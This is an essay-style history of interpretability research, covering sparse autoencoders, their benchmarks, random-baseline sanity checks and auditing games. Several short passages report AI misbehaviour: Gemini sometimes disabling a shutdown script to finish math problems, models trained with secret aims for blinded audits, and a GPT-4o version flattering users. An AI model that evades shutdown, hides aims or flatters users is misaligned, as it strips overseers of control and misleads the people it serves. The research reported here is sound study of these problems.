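On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before "Scaling Monosemanticity" appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them in full.

| Prediction, in short | Probability | Came true |
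|---|---|---|
| **People judge whether features look coherent** | 99% | Yes |
| **Researchers change behaviour with hand-picked features** | 95% | Yes |
| **A hand-picked example of a useful type of task** | 80% | Yes |
| **Fine-tuning through features beats standard methods** | 20% | No |
| **The SAE removes abilities absent from its training data** | 20% | No |
| **Researchers fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data** | 25% | No |
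| **Researchers fix a flaw that was not in that data** | 5% | No |
| **The SAE detects unusual inputs** | 15% | No |
| **Researchers make the model robust by disturbing its features in training** | 10% | No |
| **Researchers make arbitrary edits, not hand-picked ones** | 5% | No |

Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each one that didn't, where p is its probability:

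(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

This is the number of predictions that came true, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. If the ten outcomes were independent, the total would typically vary by about one in either direction, so a shortfall of 0.74 is weak support for his conclusion that the paper "underperformed" his expectations.

Which predictions came true matters more. For all three that did, Anthropic's researchers could choose examples that suited the method. Most of the other predictions required SAEs to compete with an existing technique on a practical task. Casper admired the experiments but began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

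People who replied to Casper disagreed about how much this mattered. One asked why changing the model's behaviour through its features didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had picked the edits itself and had not compared them with other ways of editing a model. Another thought it was important just to learn whether the method worked on large models, and saw value in eye-catching results that get people interested. A third largely agreed with Casper and thought people routinely overrated Anthropic's interpretability work. When Casper later made similar predictions about the next big paper, a member of DeepMind's team objected that the outcome would depend on how a laboratory divided its results between papers, which is a fair criticism of the first set too.

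The market was a bet on whether researchers anywhere would achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, using a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator presumed they had not, resolved it to "no" and invited objections, so the result doesn't show how many of the remaining seven anyone achieved.

### DeepMind changes course

As late as February 2025, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reported finding few published negative results on SAEs. Each promising result came from a single example, and the comparisons varied in quality. The researchers had wanted SAEs to succeed, but their team recalls in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early gains kept disappearing once it found a strong baseline.

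In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. In their experiment, SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They wouldn't have changed course because of that result alone, but other groups had reported similar disappointments. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

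They still found SAEs useful for exploration, such as discovering flaws in a dataset. But they suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, and wanted researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

### Attribution graphs

That same month Anthropic released a different method, the *attribution graph*, which is a diagram of the steps a model takes from a single prompt to its answer. To draw one, researchers first train *transcoders*. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses only a few features, but it predicts the output of one of the network's components from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. Researchers then substitute the transcoders for the original components and trace how each active feature affects later features and the final output. Anything the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the graph as unexplained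 error. Using these graphs, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it.

Researchers outside Anthropic had mixed opinions of attribution graphs. DeepMind's researchers later recommended them as a standard tool for anyone who already had suitable transcoders, although they thought transcoders shared many of the strengths and weaknesses of SAEs. Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's SAEs, described the approach as giving up some rigour in order to work on the largest models. These opinions don't show how many people used the graphs. Researchers still judged success as they had with SAEs, by how much of the network a few features could reproduce.

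### Proxy tasks and their critics

Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, when it gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work. For much of 2024, it had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers could see these numbers improve but didn't know how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what an SAE with a smaller error would let them do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called these "pretty mediocre metrics" and doubted that he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

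The team now recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and then choose a *proxy task*, a concrete task with checkable results that should indicate progress towards the goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, researchers can train a model to have a secret aim and ask colleagues who haven't been told the aim to identify it. The team considers a proxy task good if success at it would convince you that you were closer to the goal.

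It also advises people to try simple methods first. In one of its investigations, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutting down took priority over the problems, it always complied, so they never examined its activations. The group Palisade later found that the same instruction did not always work on other companies' models.

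For open-ended projects, the team suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a task that confirms the findings. This would have helped with SAEs. The team had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data. It learned more from testing this prediction, which was mostly wrong, than from months of reducing reconstruction error.

But proxy tasks could become another narrow measure. Some critics worry that if researchers get credit only for improving a safety-related score, discoveries about how a model works will no longer count as progress. Methods that examine a model's internals also require more resources than prompting, yet they would have to outperform it on the same tasks. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine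 Newton or Darwin trying to justify theirs. Another replied that most progress comes from small, practical improvements.

The work of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supports part of the objection. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research. One project he supervised spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant character, and the researchers looked for practical uses only after that. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it is more likely than most to find something interesting by chance.

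DeepMind's researchers accept that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that works only when a model openly admits to lying could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception. Even the hidden-aim exercise had a weakness, because some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through the training documents. The team advises researchers to keep checking a task against the goal and to replace it when success on the task no longer reflects progress toward that goal. They also point out that a proxy task can measure understanding, for instance by asking researchers to predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

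Using many different tasks makes it less likely that the whole field will optimize for one flawed metric, but it also gives each group more freedom to pick a task that suits its method, which Dehghani and colleagues called rigging the lottery. Potts makes a related case for shared benchmarks. Olah and a colleague at Anthropic had argued that a young field needs room to explore without fixed metrics. Potts has some sympathy with this, but thinks that without benchmarks a field follows fashion and already popular groups get most of the attention, whereas a good score gives an unknown researcher a way to get noticed.

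Gao defended the original ambition a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger on a program instead of guessing from its output. He argues that full understanding is also more likely to remain useful when AI systems change. He thinks the field already has good metrics for measuring progress toward it. For example, researchers can remove everything outside a supposed circuit and see whether the model still behaves the same way.

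According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics anyone has proposed, so researchers use weaker ones. He says they should gradually make these metrics stricter, but concedes that this is unattractive to authors because a stricter test makes the same achievement look less impressive. As evidence of progress, he cites a circuit from 2022 that contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret.

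DeepMind and Gao agree that researchers need feedback but disagree about what should count as feedback. DeepMind wants to judge even the most ambitious work by what it makes possible on practical tasks, while Gao is willing to judge it by how completely it explains a small model. Several people who replied to Gao were glad that different groups were trying both approaches.

### Natural language autoencoders

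Anthropic's next widely noticed method replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 7 May 2026) introduced a pair of language models. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

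Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this method as more practical than SAEs and attribution graphs, because those produce complicated results that people still have to interpret, while anyone can read a sentence. But the training goal is again reconstruction, and researchers again report explained variance. The first model could in principle score well by repeating the text that produced the activation, and an investigator would learn nothing new from that. It can also describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain.

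*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to test whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more useful. In one test, the model had to date a passage from an old book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the passage, so the descriptions brought out information that it couldn't otherwise report.

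Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 steps each. Every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Other scores also kept rising, including one for uncovering a secret word. DeepMind's team had much the same problem with SAEs, but here researchers measured it within about six months of the method's release. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped invent the method, so the measure's sponsor helped find its limits. The two researchers recommend using a wide range of tests.

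Anthropic's researchers use the method to examine new models before release. Ten days after the paper appeared, Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced a free public version on Neuronpedia, made with Anthropic. By June a general textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), described the method alongside SAEs. In October Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark found that it also worked on lightly retrained versions of a model (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Critics also responded, with papers such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

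The method has spread quickly, but that doesn't make it a new default. SAEs are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new variety in June. DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope three weeks after its post about tactical errors. In 2026 Neuronpedia launched several tools, including a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads. The field seems to be using more methods than it did in 2024.

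### Was it the method or the sponsor?

SAEs produced interesting results, and they came from a company that much of the field was already watching. We can't separate the effects of these two factors using a single history, though some comparisons within it help a little.

Language researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to representations of words by 2018 without starting a movement, so the idea alone wasn't enough to make the method popular. But those representations came from much simpler systems, which fewer people were anxious to understand. A closer comparison is with Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who were not working at Anthropic at the time. They reported similar results on small language models in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity". That two groups arrived at the method almost together suggests it had attractions of its own. Anthropic's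 paper came so soon afterwards that nobody can tell how far the method would have spread without it.

It is also hard to tell whether SAEs declined because researchers followed authority or because they judged the evidence themselves. Potts recalls that most negative results had little effect until influential insiders started to agree with them, and that opinion then changed abruptly, which suggests an information cascade. But DeepMind's team cited those same results among its reasons for moving away from SAEs, so the outsiders' evidence influenced at least the people whom others followed. Evidence was also accumulating quickly in early 2025, and some researchers may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

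Some of the interest in methods like natural language autoencoders came before Anthropic released them. Four months earlier, in January 2026, *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, pointed to the limits of SAEs and considered methods for questioning models in ordinary language, citing examples from 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic can also influence the agenda without publishing a method. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting about the field's next five years that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Other groups also have a say. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a research agenda, has authors from Anthropic, DeepMind, and several non-profits and universities.

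A better test would compare all of Anthropic's interpretability releases, including the ones that few people adopted, with similar work from less famous groups. If even Anthropic's weaker methods spread quickly, the company's standing probably matters a great deal. Merit would be the better explanation if the only methods to spread were those that did well in independent tests. To measure that spread, researchers would need to count forum posts and tool downloads as well as citations.

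## Experiments that tested interpretability's standard measures

Experiments can test the measures that researchers used to judge SAEs, although a history can't establish whether SAEs spread because they worked. In most of these experiments, a researcher applies the measure to a control that ought to fail, such as a network that has learned nothing, and checks whether the score drops.

### Saliency maps of random networks

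Researchers who explained image classifiers with saliency maps often judged a map by whether it looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that don't depend on how a map looks.

The first test replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. The second test shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new pictures, because its labels had nothing to do with the images. A map that shows why a network gives its answers should change a lot in both tests.

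The simplest maps, based on plain gradients, changed a great deal, as did the maps from a method called GradCAM. But guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, two other popular methods, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several layers had become random, but the pixels that counted for and against the answer no longer matched the original map. This method multiplies its result by the picture's pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the network does.

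Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, so anyone judging by eye might have accepted it as an explanation. Other metrics hadn't revealed the problem either. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed had scored well on them.

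Researchers have since reused the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), for instance, applied them to programs that locate objects in pictures. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and a map that changed haphazardly would also pass.

### SAEs and simpler probes

Researchers first tested whether SAEs were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team that later gave SAEs a lower priority, tried using them to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should avoid this if those features are the model's own concepts.

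The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and kept 3,850 others for the main test. The test examples came from different datasets and included wordings absent from the training data. Some were harmless requests that looked harmful.

Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it also handled similar new examples, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chats, which closed about half the gap.

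The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself, and this probe also did worse on unfamiliar examples. The SAE had apparently thrown away information that the task needed, which helps explain the other results. Explained variance can't detect this loss because it measures the size of the reconstruction error, not what the error contains.

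This result came from only one task, and it could mean that the SAE missed the concept of harmful intent or that the model has no single concept of that kind. The comparison also slightly favoured linear probes. The team had found from SAE features that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the test. Otherwise, the linear probes might have relied on them.

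In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a front-page headline or an ungrammatical sentence. They first chose whichever of five ordinary kinds of probe did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options, chose again, and checked whether results on separate test data improved. Choosing on validation data prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

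When data was plentiful, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test result fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, they handled wrong labels no better than ordinary probes did, and they often handled changed data worse.

A good description of a feature can still mislead. For example, one feature responded to mentions of living rooms and almost perfectly separated English sentences that contained the phrase from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64.

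Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Anthropic's researchers had earlier found SAE probes slightly ahead. The Anthropic team had combined feature activations from the whole text, whereas most studies use only those from the last word or word fragment. This change raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes also got a good way to combine information from the whole text, the figure dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about another positive result in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, though they warn that studies also differ in their models and data.

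The same experiments also provide evidence on whether the field's measure of progress was working. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when researchers mostly judged new designs by reconstruction and sparsity. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. The team acknowledges that probing is also a proxy. Even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

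### Steering and AxBench

Detecting a concept is different from controlling it. *Steering* means changing a model's output by altering its activations, as in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests methods for both detection and steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2.

In the steering test, the model has to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it includes the concept, how well it addresses the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

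3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that talks only about the bridge when someone asks for a recipe gets a 0.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| **LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning** | not tested | 0.615 |
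| **ReFT-r1, the AxBench team's own method** | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| **Difference in means** | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| **Linear probe** | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| **SAE feature, chosen by its published label** | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| **SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples** | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat SAEs on both tests. It takes the average activation for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't.

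The table also shows that methods can rank differently on detection and steering, so results on one test are not a reliable guide to results on the other. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAEs. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

The SAEs' poor detection score was partly due to bad feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples per concept to find the right feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A program that only counted words got 0.914, which suggests the detection test was fairly easy.

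Others had good reason to check the result, because one of the benchmark's creators, Potts, had warned the field about SAEs, and the team's own method was the best of the interpretability methods at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) did so in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They matched SAE features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting still did better.

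The rebuttal shows that AxBench partly measured label quality. It doesn't show that SAEs are as good as fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Their concepts were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. They also selected the features that best matched a concept, whereas AxBench took a sample. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

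### What SAEBench measures

Researchers who design SAEs also need to compare them with one another, and many use SAEBench for this. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced it because they thought most work relied too heavily on how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. In theory, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate entry for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, without explaining anything.

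SAEBench has eight metrics:

| Metric | What the test does |
|---|---|
| **Loss recovered** | Replaces activations with their reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts text |
| **Automated interpretability** | Asks a language model to describe a feature, then to predict from the description which passages activate it |
| **Sparse probing** | Finds the feature, or the few features, that best separate two classes and trains a probe on them |
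| **RAVEL** | Edits features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French |
| **Feature absorption** | Looks for general features with odd gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that ignores some words starting with S |
| **Unlearning** | Suppresses features to remove knowledge of one subject and checks that other knowledge survives |
| **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** | Trains a probe that confuses profession with gender, deletes the features linked to gender and checks whether the probe improves |
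| **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** | Deletes the features linked to one class and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse |

Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, was slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional measures but the best on several others. Measuring reconstruction alone would not have shown this advantage. Simpler methods beat every SAE on several of the tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks to cover many aspects of quality.

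### SAEs with random parts

If high scores on these metrics mean that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that can't learn properly should score low. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the directions in the dictionary stayed random, and training could adjust only which activations switched each feature on. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined what each feature responded to. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the directions started random and could move only a limited distance.

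| | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained variance** | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| **Automated interpretability** | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| **Sparse probing** | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| **Causal editing (RAVEL)** | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they appear, because most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and this gives a soft-frozen SAE plenty of room to learn.

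The stricter versions did clearly worse on two of the four measures, so those two measures do detect some of what training adds. The stricter versions had an explained variance of about 0.6 and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained SAEs.

Sparse probing barely distinguishes trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from random ones. At one setting, an SAE with an entirely random dictionary scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when a dictionary has tens of thousands of features, a few will match any given concept by chance. High automated interpretability scores are also easier to achieve than people assumed. About 30% of features scored above 0.7 even when what activated each feature was random.

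Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. They recommend comparing any new design with these handicapped versions, much as Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with maps of random networks.

### Artificial data with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time to make artificial activations with known features. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations and counted how many of the original directions each recovered.

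| | All features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| **TopK** | 99.9% | 43% |
| **BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka** | almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic case, where some features were rarer, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had found several times as many true features as the others. Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones.

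TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, here 20, while the other designs are more flexible. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit left TopK less room to find another way to reconstruct the data. But its success may depend on choosing the right number, which nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a different artificial dataset, with 128 features, on which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it used 20 at a time but only 23.4% when it used 50.

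In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, each feature appeared independently of the others, whereas in real text "Paris" and "France" tend to appear together. They argue that realistic data would only be harder. But their data may have been too hard in one respect, because about 20 features were active in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. Their SAEs for Gemma used 80 to 320 features in 2,304 dimensions, at most one for every seven. The experiment proves that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding its true features, but it can't show how often this happens in language models.

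### An audit of the benchmark

By 2026 SAEBench was itself a standard. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of its creators, audited six of its tests, including a newer version of sparse probing. He checked whether each test gave the same result twice, whether its scores rose as an SAE trained, whether it distinguished between similar SAEs, and whether its scores tracked true quality on artificial data.

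To measure the noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, varying only the randomness in the test. For SCR with 500 features deleted, the scores averaged 0.351 with a standard deviation of 0.022.

Suppose you run this test once on each of two SAEs and get 0.35 for the first and 0.41 for the second. Both scores contain noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.022, or 0.031. For 95% confidence one would normally multiply by 1.96, but five runs give only a rough idea of the noise, so the multiplier is 2.78:

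2.78 × √2 × 0.022 = 0.086

The gap of 0.06 is smaller than the threshold of 0.086, so the second SAE may be no better than the first. If the noise is similar for both, averaging three runs of each would lower the threshold to 0.086/√3, or about 0.05, and a gap of 0.06 would then count as real.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a higher score on spurious correlation removal (SCR), such as 0.41, could well be worse than one with a lower score. When 500 features were deleted, scores on both SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) fell as training went on. On artificial data, SCR with 500 deletions had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how closely an SAE's dictionary matched the true features, so SAEs with closer matches tended to score lower.

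SCR's correlation improved to 0.65 when only ten features were deleted, which is the usual setting, but the test still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation at the same setting was about zero, so choosing the SAE with the highest TPP score would be no better than choosing at random. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

His hardest test used four SAEs that differed in a single setting, each trained three times from different random starting points. He counted each setting of a metric as a separate measure, for a total of 34. Only seven separated the four variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those were reconstruction measures, which SAEBench was supposed to supplement. On nine of the measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

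The four variants may have been almost equally good, in which case even a sound measure wouldn't separate them. But researchers compare variants like these all the time, and Chanin argues that the field can't build on small improvements it can't detect. When he compared SAEs that differed more, the measures agreed much better.

The most reliable of the tests for comparing SAEs was the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Kantamneni and colleagues had collected the 113 datasets for a study whose results were mostly negative for SAEs.

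The audit's thresholds also help in interpreting the random controls. Korznikov and colleagues found a difference of 0.03 in sparse probing between trained and partly random SAEs. The threshold for a single run of the original test, using one feature, is 0.035, so a single run might not have detected that difference. The gap in automated interpretability, also 0.03, exceeds that test's threshold of 0.016, which suggests that training does make features a little easier to describe.

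### What an interpretability score leaves out

Automated interpretability checks whether a description fits the passages that activate a feature. It is much worse at showing whether the feature fails to activate on passages it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures by showing a language model the passages that activated a feature, asking it to write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new passages also activated the feature.

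Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2%) responded to a fifth or fewer. These percentages are small, but the researchers had already excluded almost 80% of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The remaining features were probably simpler than average.

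To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with the originals, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

Tian and colleagues also found that features became less sensitive, on average, as dictionaries got larger. Larger dictionaries usually improve reconstruction and interpretability scores, so a team that relied on those scores could make its features less sensitive without noticing.

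Another problem is that the usual score counts every feature equally. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) and found that the features with the largest share of the activation were harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequently active features made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input in the median SAE, and more than 30% in some others.

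If ten features in a dictionary of 10,000 score 0.5 for interpretability and the rest score 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.90. Weighting each feature by its share of the activation lowers the average to 0.87 when the ten make up 7.8% of the activation, and to 0.78 when they make up 30%. Someone using the SAE to explain a particular answer would meet those ten features far more often than their weight in the ordinary average suggests. Smith and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2025 and tried weighting features by how often they were active.

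Zhang and Wang think the more basic problem is that researchers kept adding metrics without saying what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were for. They propose that SAEs should provide a set of basic units people can use to explain a model's behaviour. From this goal they derive five requirements, including that each feature should represent one concept and no two features should represent the same one. Stating the goal makes it clearer why a metric matters, but it doesn't supply the missing ground truth.

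The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, also from October, instead separates four claims about SAEs: that they recover the true features, that people can understand those features, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. For instance, researchers have changed a model's answer by editing a direction in its activations that seemed to represent a concept. Part of that direction matched the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other part could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit worked by connecting the two, so it did not show how the model usually reached its answer. A high score for causal editing could in principle arise the same way.

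### Finding things nobody was looking for

Almost all of these experiments tested SAEs on targets chosen in advance. Supporters can reasonably object that this misses the main advantage of SAEs, which is that they provide a list of features to browse when nobody knows what to look for.

There is some evidence for this. DeepMind's team used SAEs to find the formatting clues in its data, as described above. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature seemed not to match the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for about 25% of them. In another dataset, SAE features showed that texts written by AI usually ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space. A classifier could have used that difference without learning anything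 about style.

Kantamneni and colleagues then found both problems again with ordinary logistic regression. They correctly concluded that SAEs were not necessary, but they already knew what to look for the second time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought to look without the SAE. They also point out that SAEs have a practical advantage, because websites such as Neuronpedia already describe SAE features, while someone with an ordinary probe has to work out what it responds to.

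In an August 2025 essay that doesn't discuss SAEs, Potts defended interpretability more broadly. He gave several examples to answer the complaint that the field never improves AI systems. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a new way of visualising networks to design a record-setting ImageNet classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later influenced the design of language models. He thought it unwise to dismiss a whole area of research, since neural networks had once been unfashionable too.

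Potts conceded much more about safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used interpretability to find the cause. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to offer. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he wrote, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term while investing in interpretability for the long term.

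### Auditing games

In a blinded auditing game, teams look for a secret aim that the organisers have trained into a model. Such a game could supply the kind of evidence that Potts was missing. The organisers know the answer, so they can reject an explanation that is plausible but wrong. Nobody tells the teams what to look for, so the game also measures discovery, which a probing test does not.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which four teams tried to find a model's secret aim. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find the aim. Smith and colleagues, otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, considered this sort of open-ended investigation one of the most promising uses of SAEs.

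But the game couldn't show how much the SAEs had contributed, because the successful teams had other tools as well. To find out, organisers would have to give SAEs to a random selection of teams and keep everything else the same. If SAEs raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, the experiment would need about 40 teams with SAEs and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI agents could replace the human teams, which would make an experiment of that size practical, although a tool that helps an AI agent might not help a person as much.

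Researchers know the answer in these games because they planted the hidden aim on purpose, but an aim that develops by accident in ordinary training might leave different traces. Success in many games with different kinds of hidden aim would be more convincing than success in a single game, especially if the tool's makers did not design the games.

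## Case histories: releases that set measures of general capability

A company that releases a popular AI model can spread a test by publishing the model's score on it. According to Eriksson and colleagues, developers often introduce a benchmark along with a new model, and if the model becomes popular, later researchers cite and reuse the benchmark too. The benchmark's makers may not have intended it to become a standard, and may have chosen its contents for convenience. In the 1970s, for example, image-processing researchers who needed a test picture scanned part of a centrefold because, in the most credible account, "someone happened to walk in with a recent issue" of *Playboy*. Others used the picture for decades.

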